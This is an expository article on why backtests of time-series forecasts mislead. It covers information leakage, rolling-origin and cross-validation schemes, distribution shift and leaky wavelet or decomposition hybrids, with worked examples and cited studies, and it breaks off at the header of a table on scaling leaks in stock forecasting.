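# Why backtests mislead time-series forecasters: leakage, selection and regime change

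## What a backtest measures and what it assumes

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as monthly inflation, weekly hospital admissions or the daily electricity use of a house. Forecasters estimate later values from earlier ones, sometimes with the help of other data, and the people who rely on the forecasts want to know how large the errors will be. Forecasters can't measure those errors in advance, so they usually run a backtest instead. They hide a stretch of the past from a method, use the method to forecast that stretch, and compare the forecasts with what happened. Economists call these forecasts "pseudo-out-of-sample", and *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) reviews the statistical tests for comparing two models on them.

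### Origins, horizons and errors

Every forecast has an origin, the time when the forecaster makes it, and a horizon, how far ahead of the origin it reaches. The forecast may use only information available at its origin. If a utility forecasts Wednesday's demand on Sunday night, the origin is Sunday night and the horizon is three days. The notation $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ denotes the forecast for period $t+h$ from origin $t$.

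Forecasters can easily break the rule about available information by accident. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives the example of a one-day-ahead model whose inputs include summary statistics for the whole current day. The model cannot run until midnight, when the day's data are complete, so staff who work from nine to five get the forecast the next morning, when it is a same-day forecast. A backtest that scores it as a one-day-ahead forecast relies on data that its users would not have had in time. This is an example of leakage, in which information from after the forecast origin reaches the model, its inputs or the choice of test questions.

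Fitting a model means setting the adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, so that its output matches the data from before the origin as closely as possible. Scoring means comparing the forecasts with the outcomes and boiling the differences down to one number. A common choice is the mean absolute error, which for forecasts $h$ steps ahead from $K$ different origins $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$ is

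$$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,y_{\tau_k+h} - \hat{y}_{\tau_k+h|\tau_k}\right|.$$

It has the same units as the series. Squaring the errors before averaging them gives more weight to large misses.

A score means little without a simple benchmark to compare it with. The usual benchmark is the naïve forecast, which repeats the last known value over the whole horizon. On a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus fresh noise, no method can beat the naïve forecast except by chance. Hewamalage and colleagues tested it on a set of daily exchange rates that machine-learning papers often use. Its errors were lower than those of Autoformer, an elaborate neural network, at all four horizons from 96 to 720 days. The paper that introduced Autoformer did not include this benchmark.

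### Which periods a model learns from

Backtests differ mainly in how they divide the data between fitting and scoring. The table shows how the main schemes divide a series of ten periods when the forecaster always forecasts two periods at a time.

| Scheme | Fits on periods | Scores on periods |
|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 1–8 | 9–10 |
| Rolling origin, expanding window | 1–3, then 1–4, 1–5, 1–6, 1–7, 1–8 | 4–5, then 5–6, 6–7, 7–8, 8–9, 9–10 |
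| Rolling origin, sliding window | 1–3, then 2–4, 3–5, 4–6, 5–7, 6–8 | 4–5, then 5–6, 6–7, 7–8, 8–9, 9–10 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, shuffled (one fold of five) | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 7 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, blocked (one fold of five) | 1–4 and 7–10 | 5–6 |
| Blocked, with a gap of one period (one fold of five) | 1–3 and 8–10 | 5–6 |

The simplest backtest is the single holdout, or fixed-origin evaluation. It gives only one error for each step of the horizon, so anything unusual about the held-out periods directly affects the score. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that an outlier or a sudden change of level can let a poor model beat a more suitable one.

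Rolling-origin evaluation moves the origin forward step by step and scores a new forecast each time. The standard reference is Tashman (2000), *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*. Researchers had already studied which series and error measures to use, but had not analyzed how to run the test itself, and this made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare. Tashman set out the choices of where to split the series, whether the origin and the fitting window each stay fixed or roll, and whether to use one test period or several. For a single series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin, using more than one test period, and re-estimating the model's coefficients at each origin, which the paper calls recalibration. The alternative, updating, adds the new observations but keeps the old coefficients. In practice the choice often depends on how much computation refitting takes. Forecasters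 routinely refit small statistical models at every origin but retrain large machine-learning models only occasionally.

An expanding window uses all the data up to the origin, so later fits use more data than earlier ones. A sliding window drops the oldest period whenever a new one is added. Long windows give more precise estimates if the series behaves the same way throughout, and short ones recover faster after a change. Window length is therefore another choice the forecaster has to make, and Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, warn that trying many lengths and testing each one risks data snooping, which means finding a pattern by looking often enough.

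The forecaster must also decide whether every origin needs a full set of outcomes. Svetunkov gives an example with 25 observations, eight origins and a horizon of three. If the origins run from 15 to 22, each has all three outcomes. If they run from 17 to 24, the fits use more data, but the last two origins lack some outcomes, which leaves eight one-step errors, seven two-step errors and only six three-step errors.

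*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) applies this scheme to 38 houses over a test period of 359 days. It places an origin every seventh day, 48 in all. From each origin, every model forecasts the next 30 days for each house, which makes 54,720 forecasts per model. The 180 days before the test period serve only for tuning, and the fitting data all come from before those 180 days. The design is careful, but every origin falls on a Sunday, so the one-day-ahead scores cover only Mondays.

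K-fold cross-validation comes from fields where the order of the data does not matter. The analyst splits the data into k parts, usually after shuffling, and scores each part with a model fitted on the others, whatever their dates. Every observation is used for both fitting and scoring, which is valuable if the series is short. But in the table's shuffled fold, the model that forecasts period 7 has been fitted on periods 6 and 8. Hewamalage and colleagues describe this as a change from forecasting to filling in missing values. Filling in a value is much easier than forecasting it if neighboring values resemble each other. Some models, including exponential smoothing, cannot handle the gaps at all.

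*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes three variants of cross-validation that make the fitting data less dependent on the scored data. Blocked cross-validation does not shuffle the observations, so each fold is an unbroken stretch. The hv-blocked version also removes the observations on either side of the scored stretch. Modified cross-validation shuffles, but removes from the fitting data any observations close in time to a scored point. All three still let a model learn from periods later than the ones it forecasts, as the blocked row of the table shows with periods 7 to 10.

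Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, compared three models of daily particulate pollution at 425 European and 365 American stations. Replacing a single split with a rolling origin changed the winning model at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. These changes alone do not show which scheme estimated the true error more accurately, and a scheme can misjudge the size of the errors and still rank the models correctly.

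None of the schemes scores the model that goes into use. After the backtest, the forecaster normally refits the chosen method on the latest data. In the sliding-window example, that means periods 8 to 10, and the backtest never fits a model on those three periods. The score therefore measures how well the method performs when fitted on other periods. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a version of this for ordinary linear regression on independent data, where cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted.

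### Stationarity and shift

A backtest is a guide to the future only if the future resembles the past in the ways that matter to the method. To put this exactly, let $P_t$ be the probability distribution from which the data of period $t$ come, let $T$ be the last period on record, and let $T+s$ be a later period in which the method will be in use. The backtest takes for granted that

$$P_t = P_{T+s} \quad \text{for every past period } t.$$

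A series is strictly stationary if this holds at all times and the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values is also the same wherever the run starts. Cerqueira and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and a correlation between two values that depends only on how far apart they are. A stationary series can still be very noisy, as a long record of dice rolls is. If $P_t \neq P_{T+s}$ for some past period, there is distribution shift, which machine-learning researchers often call concept drift.

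A series' distribution can shift in several ways. Suppose a utility's daily demand has averaged 100 megawatts. In gradual drift, the average rises by half a megawatt a month, and periods close together have nearly the same distribution. In a regime change, or structural break, the average jumps to 130 when a factory opens and stays there. With recurring regimes, it alternates, say between 100 in summer and 130 in winter, so an old distribution returns. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) divides slow changes further. The new pattern may appear more and more often alongside the old one until it dominates, or the series may pass through intermediate states.

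Whether a change is "sudden" or "lasting" depends on the time scale. A six-month transition is abrupt in a yearly series but slow in an hourly one. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) argue that such terms need numbers. Their definitions include a maximum duration for an abrupt change, a minimum duration for a stable state, and a separate category, "blip drift", for a series that leaves a state and soon returns to it. A week of freak weather and a new factory, for example, may look identical for the first seven days. The definitions also separate the size of a change from its speed.

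Under shift, a backtest still measures the average error over a mixture of past distributions, as Baranovski (2026) puts it in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*. In the sliding-window example, six windows of two periods make twelve scored slots. Periods 5 to 9 fill two slots each, periods 4 and 10 fill one each, and periods 1 to 3 fill none. The target period, $T+s$, has no weight. Under gradual drift, the late windows are the better guide because they are closest to $T+s$. With recurring regimes, an old window from the same phase of the cycle may be closer to $T+s$ in distribution than last month's window.

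The hardest case is a regime change that comes after the data end, because no way of splitting the data can reveal it. Hewamalage and colleagues write that even rolling-origin evaluation would then "grossly underestimate" the error. Such changes are also a common cause of serious failures. In *Forecasting*, a review of the whole field by some eighty researchers, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) attribute systematic forecast failures to wrong measurements of the situation at the forecast origin and unforeseen shifts in the average level of a series.

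### Three parts of the gap

Deployment error is a method's error on data that arrive after the method has been chosen. It is often larger than the reported backtest score. Two other quantities, which lie between these two, help explain why.

The honest past error is the average error that the method would make under the conditions of the backtest period if every forecast used only information available at its origin, and if the models had as much fitting data as the one that goes into use. The expected score is the average that the backtest, run exactly as the forecaster ran it, would give over many alternative histories from the same process. The reported score is what came out on the one history that occurred. With these in hand the gap splits exactly:

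$$\underbrace{D - R}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{(D - H)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{(H - E)}_{\text{leakage and other flaws}} + \underbrace{(E - R)}_{\text{luck}},$$

where $D$ is the deployment error, $H$ the honest past error, $E$ the expected score and $R$ the reported score.

Suppose the utility's backtest reports a mean absolute error of 8.0 megawatts, but the method's error in use averages 12.0. The gap is 4.0 megawatts, half the reported error. Luck accounts for 0.6 of it, because the same backtest would have averaged 8.6 on other histories of the same kind. Leakage accounts for 1.4, because the backtest gave the model the temperatures that were later measured, when a real forecaster would have had only a weather forecast. Without the leak, the average error would have been 10.0. The remaining 2.0 comes from the shift that occurs when the factory opens.

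The parts need different remedies. A longer backtest reduces the effect of luck, but in this example the score would settle at 8.6, which is still far too low. Stopping the leak would raise the expected score to 10.0. No change to the scoring could remove the remaining 2.0, which the utility could have foreseen only by knowing about the factory or finding something similar in the record.

Any of the parts can be negative. A calm year after a turbulent one makes the shift part negative. A flaw in scoring can also raise the backtest error, for instance when the early windows of an expanding scheme fit on much less data than the final model. Parts of opposite sign can cancel, so a backtest that matched the later error may still have had a leak.

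Luck tends to affect a backtest's score more than the usual error bars suggest, even on data without drift. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 candidate inputs, and computed standard confidence intervals from ten-fold cross-validation. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended 10%. Each observation is used for fitting in some folds and for scoring in another, so the folds' errors are correlated, which the standard formula doesn't account for. Luck also has a larger effect when a forecaster tries many methods and keeps the one with the best score, since that method was probably lucky.

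At first, only the reported score is available. The deployment error can be measured later, but the two quantities in between have to be estimated, for example by rerunning the backtest without the leak. A deployment error measured over a few periods also reflects luck, which is easy to mistake for shift. Each case below involves estimating, as far as the data allow, how much of the gap belongs to each part.

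### Ensembles and their weights

Some of those cases concern ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models or people. The usual combination is a weighted average, $\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i \hat{y}_i$, with weights that add up to one. Averaging helps because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If one model forecasts 90, another forecasts 120, and the outcome is 100, the average of 105 is closer than either. Equal weights need no past data. Trained weights, which John Bates and Clive Granger proposed in a 1969 paper, are based on the members' past accuracy and so depend on a backtest. If two models have uncorrelated errors that average zero, with variances of 4 and 12, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The ensemble's error then has a variance of 3, compared with 4 for equal weights. If a regime change swaps the two models' variances, the ensemble's variance rises to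 7 with the same trained weights but stays at 4 with equal weights. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the simple average often beats more complicated weighting in practice.

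## Which validation scheme comes closest on series that drift

Researchers can test a validation scheme on a set of series by hiding the last part of each and using the scheme to estimate a model's error from the rest. Then they refit the model on all the visible data and measure its error on the hidden part. The estimate is optimistic if it is below the measured error and pessimistic if it is above. In these experiments, the most accurate scheme depends on whether a series drifts, how strongly, and whether the drift ever reverses.

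### When shuffling does no harm

Shuffled k-fold cross-validation lets a model learn from periods on both sides of the one it forecasts. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, argued that this is acceptable for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from its own last few values, called lags. The analyst can put each outcome in a table row with the lags before it and then shuffle the rows, and the model still forecasts each outcome from earlier values.

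The remaining danger is that the fitted model contains information about the noise in the outcome it forecasts. Let the outcome in row $t$ be $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the part that the past determines and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If $\hat\mu_t$ is the forecast of a model fitted on other rows, its average squared error is

$$E\big[(y_t-\hat\mu_t)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + E\big[(\mu_t-\hat\mu_t)^2\big] - 2\,E\big[\hat\mu_t\,\varepsilon_t\big].$$

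The noise variance and the model's inaccuracy would also be present on fresh data from the same process. The last term is the leak, which is zero if the forecast is unrelated to the noise in row $t$, as with independent data. Bergmeir and colleagues treat it as negligible for an autoregressive model with uncorrelated errors, so that k-fold estimates the true error correctly on average. In their simulations of 200-value series from three stationary processes, k-fold estimated the error more accurately than a holdout as long as the model had the right form.

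The argument fails if the model leaves out something that matters. Suppose a series depends on its last two values but the model uses only one. The effect of the missing lag ends up in the errors, so errors close together in time become correlated. In a smooth series, neighboring rows also have similar inputs, so a flexible model that fits the noise in row 8 also fits part of the noise in row 7. This makes the last term positive and the score too low. Ecologists have the same problem. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) warn in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* that random cross-validation seriously underestimates error when dependence in the data remains in a model's residuals, the errors left after fitting.

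Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, built an extreme example from data with nothing to forecast. The daily returns were independent noise. The target was the sum of the next 20 returns, so targets one day apart shared 19 of their 20 terms. The inputs were four moving averages of past returns, which also change slowly. The model found the row with the most similar inputs, usually a close neighbor in time, and copied its target. The true correlation between forecast and outcome was zero, but shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave an estimate of 0.318. Using five unshuffled blocks gave 0.004. The blocks used just as much future data, but only rows near the edge of a block had close neighbors in the fitting data.

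Li also removed the rows nearest to each scored row. The false correlation was 0.340 with none removed, 0.134 with two removed on each side, 0.023 with eight, and practically zero with sixteen or more. The leak depended on how close the future data lay to the scored row. A gap can therefore stop this kind of leak, but it does not correct for differences between old and new periods.

Forecasters can check for correlated residuals before they rely on k-fold. Caceres and Hyndman's R function *CVar* combines k-fold cross-validation for autoregressive models with a Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation among residuals at several lags (24 by default). On a short series, the test can easily miss a modest correlation.

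K-fold is not exactly right even when the residuals are uncorrelated. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, shows this for the simplest autoregression, in which each value is a fixed multiple $\rho$ of the last one plus noise. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ affects $y_t$, which is the input of the next row, and so affects every later value. An estimate of $\rho$ from those later rows therefore depends on $\varepsilon_t$, and the leak term is generally not zero. The last row is an exception because all its fitting data come earlier. The bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one wins. It disappears as the series grows, but Lusompa does not estimate its size. The good results at 200 values suggest that it is usually much less serious than leaving out a lag.

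### Real series with and without drift

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič thought the early tests had favored cross-validation because they used stationary, mostly artificial series and compared cross-validation, which averages over many folds, with a single holdout. They compared eleven schemes on 174 real series from fields such as finance, energy and meteorology, each with at least 500 values. A statistical test classed 97 of the series as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. Each scheme estimated the forecasting error from the first 70% of a series, and the researchers measured the true error on the last 30%. They then ranked the schemes on each series by the absolute difference between the estimated and true error.

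They also repeated the earlier kind of simulation, using an autoregression of three lags, a moving-average process, and a seasonal process modeled on accidental deaths in the United States. They generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each. The single holdout did poorly on all three, and cross-validation in blocks did better, as the earlier studies had found. But schemes that kept the time order and scored several blocks were also competitive. On the autoregression, an expanding window with a gap before each scored block did best.

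On the 97 stationary real series, blocked cross-validation ranked best, while the shuffled and modified versions ranked worst. On the 77 non-stationary series, the best scheme was a repeated holdout, which picks ten origins at random, fits on a long window before each one and scores a shorter window after it. Blocked cross-validation came next, and shuffled cross-validation was again last. The results were similar for a rule-based model, a random forest and a regularized linear model, and hardly changed when the visible part of the series varied between 100 and 900 values. The ranks varied widely from one series to another, and no scheme was best on all of them.

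Most of the schemes were pessimistic. Shuffled and modified cross-validation were optimistic, and so were two schemes without leakage, which refit the model after every observation on an expanding or a sliding window. Those two were probably optimistic because their model was never more than one step out of date, whereas in the final test it had to forecast the last 30% of the series without refitting. A backtest that respects time order can therefore still be optimistic if it refits the model more often than the forecaster will.

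### Drift in controlled amounts

Researchers cannot control how much a real series drifts, so they cannot use real series to measure how much drift it takes to change the ranking of validation schemes. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, instead generated artificial series from autoregressions whose mean, coefficients or noise variance changed over time by a set amount. Each series had 10,000 values, with the last 2,000 held out. Schnaubelt repeated every experiment 1,000 times with linear regression, a random forest and a small neural network.

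Schnaubelt compared eight schemes. Two were last-block schemes, which scored the final 10% or 30% of the visible data. Three were forms of cross-validation: shuffled, blocked, and blocked with a gap. The other three moved the origin forward ten times, using an expanding window, a sliding window, or an expanding window that scored all later data each time instead of just the next block. The error measure was the share of the series' variance that the forecasts failed to explain. The table gives the typical size of each scheme's mistake in estimating that share with linear regression, in percentage points, calculated from Schnaubelt's mean squared errors.

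| Scheme | No drift | Mean jumps | Coefficients fade by 10% | Coefficients jump | Coefficients cycle | Noise variance falls by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10% | 3.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Last 30% | 2.1 | 12.8 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled cross-validation | 1.8 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 1.8 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Expanding window, next block | 1.9 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
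| Expanding window, all later data | 2.0 | 12.4 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Without drift, cross-validation comes closest, though its lead over the expanding windows is small. Jumps in the mean hurt shuffled cross-validation most. Its score was too optimistic by 10.2 points on average, compared with 2.8 for blocked cross-validation and 1.1 for an expanding window that scores the next block. Shuffling puts every level at which the model is scored into the fitting data, but the hidden data may be at a new level.

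When the coefficients fade, the series becomes harder to forecast, and every scheme underestimates the error. The average bias is 3.2 points for shuffled cross-validation, 3.0 for blocked, 1.8 for the expanding window and 0.8 for the last 10%. The last 10% has the smallest bias because it is closest to the hidden data. But it has only 800 values to score, so its estimate is noisier and typically further off than the expanding window's. If the coefficients rise and fall in cycles, old periods become relevant again and cross-validation comes closest. It also does well when only the noise variance changes.

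Schnaubelt then raised the fade in steps, from nothing to 30% of the coefficients' initial size over the whole series. Up to a fade of about 6%, all schemes except the last block did about equally well. Between 6% and 18%, the expanding windows had the lowest error, and above 18%, the last block did. When the model had to forecast only the direction of the next change, cross-validation was not clearly worse until the fade reached about 15%. These thresholds come from linear models on 10,000 values with a steady fade, and a forecaster cannot look them up for a real series, but they show that a scheme can stop being the best after a fairly small change in the process.

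Schnaubelt explains the ranges with an approximation for a model with one lag. Let $\phi_f$ be the coefficient in the middle of the fitting period, $\phi_s$ the coefficient when the model is scored, and $n$ the number of fitting observations. If we leave out a small term for the curvature of the drift, the share of variance that the model explains is

$$R^2 \approx \phi_s^2 - (\phi_s-\phi_f)^2 - \frac{1-\phi_f^2}{n}.$$

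Suppose the coefficient was 0.7 for a long time and has now fallen to 0.6. A fold from the old period, with 1,000 fitting observations, gives an $R^2$ of about 0.49. The model in use achieves about 0.35, which is 0.36 minus 0.01 for the outdated coefficient and 0.0005 for estimation error. About 13 points of the 14-point gap arise because the series has become less predictable, and only one comes from the outdated coefficient. Cross-validation's advantage is a larger $n$, which reduces only the estimation error. In this example, that error is as large as the loss from the outdated coefficient at 51 observations and trivial at 1,000.

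The same trade-off appears when the series gets longer and the total fade stays at 10%. Below about 2,000 values, cross-validation, especially in blocks, gave the best estimates. On the longest series, of up to 50,000 values, validating on the last block was best, because that block is closest in time to the hidden data and the error in estimating the coefficients is negligible with so many observations.

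Schnaubelt's last experiment used daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015. Each of 1,000 trials took 250 stocks over about five years and trained a model to forecast whether a stock would beat that day's median return. All eight schemes underestimated the share of wrong forecasts. For the random forest, shuffled cross-validation was typically off by 1.04 percentage points, while the expanding window that scored all later data was off by 0.53. Half a point is a lot here because such models are right only about 54% of the time, four points better than a coin toss.

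### Why a rolling origin errs in both directions

Moving the forecast origin forward prevents a model from learning from the future, but it does not make the score unbiased. Suppose a utility has five years of data, and its method has an average error of $8 + 48/n$ megawatts when fitted on $n$ months. A backtest with an expanding window fits on 24, 36 and 48 months, with errors of 10.0, 9.3 and 9.0, which average 9.4. The final model is fitted on all 60 months, so under the same conditions its error would be 8.8, and the backtest overstates it by 0.6 megawatts. If a factory then opens and adds 2.0 megawatts to the error, the model's actual error is 10.8, and the backtest understates it by 1.4.

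In Schnaubelt's simulations, the expanding window that scored the next block overestimated the error by 0.4 points without drift and underestimated it by 1.8 points when the coefficients faded. Shuffled cross-validation, which trains on 90% of the visible data in each fold, was almost unbiased without drift.

Li proved that no scheme can avoid this conflict while keeping the time order. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the series in the smallest fitting window and $\beta$ the share that the scheme scores. If every model learns only from data before the periods it forecasts, then

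$$\alpha + \beta \le 1.$$

The model that forecasts the earliest scored point can train only on the data before it. To score 80% of a series, a forecaster must therefore fit at least one model on 20% of it or less. Later training windows can be longer, but their average length still falls short of the full series. If ten equal blocks cover the second half of the data, the expanding windows contain 72.5% of the series on average.

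The shortage of data can also change which model wins. Complex models usually need more data than simple ones, so a backtest with short windows favors simple models that might lose after a refit on the full series. Li suggests reporting each window's error and size, not only the average error. The utility's errors of 10.0, 9.3 and 9.0 fall toward the final model's 8.8. If the series drifts, though, the errors may fall only because recent months were easier to forecast, which would make the trend across windows misleading.

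Shortening the scored period to get longer fitting windows carries a different risk, because more of the record goes unscored. Li considers two processes that look identical over the scored share $\beta$ of the record but whose errors differ by $\Delta$ elsewhere. The scores can't distinguish them, so for at least one process the estimate of average error over the whole record must be off by at least $(1-\beta)\Delta/2$. With 40% of the record scored and a difference of 5 megawatts, that is 1.5 megawatts. Li concludes that a gap removes only the leak caused by dependence between neighboring observations, and that forecasters who fear drift should test the full procedure they will use, including any tuning, with a moving origin.

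### When new series appear

Recent neural forecasters often learn from thousands of series and are then applied to series that did not exist during training, such as the sales of a new product. A backtest that hides only the end of each known series does not test this. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared that kind of backtest with six schemes that also split the data by series, fitting on the past of some series and scoring on the future of others. They used ten neural-network designs on 11 datasets with 5,776 series in total, and held out 30% of the series for the final test.

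The ordinary split by time gave the most accurate estimates of error. Error here is the forecast's mean absolute error divided by that of a simple seasonal forecast, which repeats the values from one season earlier. The time split's estimates were off by 0.109 on average, and those of the other schemes by 0.120 to 0.141. The time split was too optimistic in 32% of cases, compared with about 26% for four of the six alternatives. All seven schemes were pessimistic more often than not, as most were on the 174 real series. The final model is trained on more data than the backtested ones, which probably explains much of the pessimism.

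However, the time split was the worst at choosing a model. The models it selected had an average error of 0.883 on the final test, compared with 0.857 to 0.877 for the other schemes. About two thirds of its gap to the best scheme comes from one dataset of 21 weather series, so the averages overstate how general the advantage of splitting by series is. When all the series were visible from the start, that advantage disappeared and the time split chose the best models, with an average error of 0.849 against 0.859 to 0.871.

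A validation scheme whose error estimates are accurate on average may still pick the wrong model if those estimates favor some candidates over others. The forecaster therefore has to decide whether the backtest is meant to choose a model or to predict its error. Cerqueira and colleagues tested only the arrival of new series and left gradual drift within each series to future work, so Schnaubelt's three ranges still rest on the 2019 simulations.

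## Models that transform the whole series before splitting it

A rolling origin controls which rows a model trains on, but not how the values in those rows were computed. Many researchers in river-flow, energy and price forecasting build hybrid forecasters, which smooth a series or decompose it into slow and fast components and then train a model on the result. If they transform the full series before splitting it, the inputs in a row can depend on later periods, so the backtest leaks even though it keeps the rows in time order.

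### How the future reaches the inputs

Suppose a series is pure noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The best forecast is always zero, and its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$. A researcher smooths the series with a centered average,

$$s_t = \frac{y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1}}{3},$$

and forecasts $y_{t+1}$ from $s_t$, $y_t$ and $y_{t-1}$. Rearranging the average gives

$$y_{t+1} = 3s_t - y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

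A linear regression that takes the average of three consecutive values and the first two of those values as inputs can predict the third exactly. It needs only a few rows to find the right coefficients, which are 3, −1 and −1. If the values are 2, −1 and 5, their average is 2, and the prediction is 3 × 2 − 2 − (−1) = 5. The error is therefore zero in every window of a rolling-origin evaluation, whether the fitting window expands or slides. A gap before the scored block doesn't help, because each scored row's input includes an average calculated using the outcome.

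At a real origin, the forecaster cannot calculate $s_t$ because $y_{t+1}$ has not happened yet. If they substitute the average of the two known values, the model's forecast becomes $(y_{t-1}+y_t)/2$ and its mean squared error becomes $1.5\sigma^2$, which is 50% worse than always forecasting zero. The leak made the score too good and left the model dependent on an input that is unavailable in use. The previous period's average, $s_{t-1}$, would have been a legitimate input because it uses no value later than $y_t$.

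The transforms in published hybrids are more elaborate but have the same problem. A wavelet transform slides a short set of weights, called a filter, along the series to separate fast changes from slow ones. *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework* (Quilty, 2018) gives an example with a series of 32 values and a filter of four weights. In one common version, a first pass calculates a coefficient for each period from that period's value and the three before it. A second pass turns the coefficients into a component of the original series. The component for period 16 combines the coefficients for periods 16 to 19, so it needs data from three periods ahead.

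Empirical mode decomposition, another popular method, repeatedly draws smooth curves through the peaks and troughs of a series and subtracts their average. The curves near the end of the record depend on where the next peak falls. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites earlier work in which adding one new observation significantly altered the resulting components.

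These practices are widespread. Quilty counted 210 papers from 2003 to 2018 on wavelet forecasting in hydrology and water resources, and 191 used the discrete wavelet transform, which has this flaw. In *VMDNet* (2025), Feng, Tao and colleagues still described decomposing an entire series before training as prevalent.

### Rerunning the models on past data only

Quilty forecast Montreal's water demand one day ahead with two versions of the same regression model, using the same filter and six levels of decomposition. One version used a transform that needs future values, and the other used a one-sided transform, which needs only present and past values. The version with future values had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.940, compared with 0.916 for the one-sided version. On this measure, 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means forecasts no better than the average of the series.

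The difference looks small, but the leaky version's errors were close to zero until the last days of the record, when its forecasts failed completely. Without those days it would have scored almost 1. The clean version's errors stayed within roughly 100 megalitres a day throughout. At the end of a record the transform has no later values, so it fills in substitutes from elsewhere in the series. A forecaster in real use is always at the end of the record, so only those last days indicate how the leaky model would perform.

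Hewamalage and colleagues ran a similar test on a random walk, for which the naïve forecast is the best possible. They decomposed the series with empirical mode decomposition, forecast most components with random forests, and scored 20-step forecasts from 50 origins. The naïve forecast had a root mean squared error of 3.46. The hybrid method's error was 3.12 when they decomposed the whole series once, and 5.65 when they repeated the decomposition at each origin using only past data. The leak made a method that was 63% worse than the naïve forecast look 10% better. The leaky hybrid's lead was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067), but the clean hybrid was clearly worse than the naïve forecast.

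The damage can be smaller. *Bio-Inspired Metaheuristic Optimization of a DWT–BiLSTM Architecture for Wind Speed Forecasting* found that over 99.9% of the training coefficients were the same whether or not the wavelet transform could use later data, because a short filter lets later data change only the values next to the split. This comparison covers only the training data, so the inputs at the scored origins need the same check. The study's error measure was a bigger problem. The hybrid's skill relative to the naïve forecast was +0.44 when scored on the separate components, but −0.55 when the researchers added the components back together and scored the wind speed itself, meaning that the naïve forecast was better.

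Some researchers decompose the training and test data separately. This keeps test data out of the training inputs, but an early value in the decomposed test block can still depend on later ones. *Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms* compares a decomposition of the full 91-day record with a separate decomposition of each block. That comparison can measure the leak between blocks but not the leak within the test block, because both versions decompose the whole test block at once.

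### Decomposing without the future

*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), a paper on electricity load, lists three remedies. The forecaster can extend the series with simple forecasts before decomposing it, decompose only the window of recent values that the model receives, or decompose all the data up to each origin and give the model only the latest values. A centered average within the model's input window is harmless because every value in the window is known at the origin.

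Quilty's remedy is a one-sided transform, but even this has no earlier data to use at the start of the record. With a filter of $L$ weights and $J$ levels of decomposition, the forecaster has to discard the first

$$L_J = (2^J - 1)(L - 1) + 1$$

values. One rainfall study used a filter of 102 weights and three levels, so the formula gives 708 values. The study had only about 350 months of data, so the edge of the record affected every input. Its reported score on the validation data was nevertheless 0.890 out of a possible 1.

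Decomposition that avoids leakage is harder to use. Feng and colleagues note that components from short windows often overlap and that the same component can mean something different from one window to the next. Their model decomposes each 336-hour input window separately and supplies the network with each component's typical frequency. In forecasts of Polish electricity demand 336 hours ahead, the mean squared error was 0.231 with decomposition and 0.249 without it. Leak-free decomposition may therefore help, though the version without it also had a simpler network, which could explain part of the difference.

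### Scaling and other small leaks

Forecasters usually rescale their inputs before training, for example by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If they calculate the mean and standard deviation from the full series, future data affects every input. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in stock forecasting. The study kept the time-ordered split, the models and the trading rule fixed, and changed one other rule at a time. In the clean version, the inputs use data up to the close of one day, and the portfolio buys the top-ranked tenth of stocks at the next day's open.

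The table shows results for five-day forecasts of 439 large American stocks, tested year by year from 2016 to 2024. The measure is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, after trading costs. The last three columns show how much each leak added to the ratio.

| Model | Clean Sharpe ratio | Rolling inputs reach three days ahead | Full day's data used to buy at that day's open | Scaling with full-sample statistics |
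|---|---|---|---|---|
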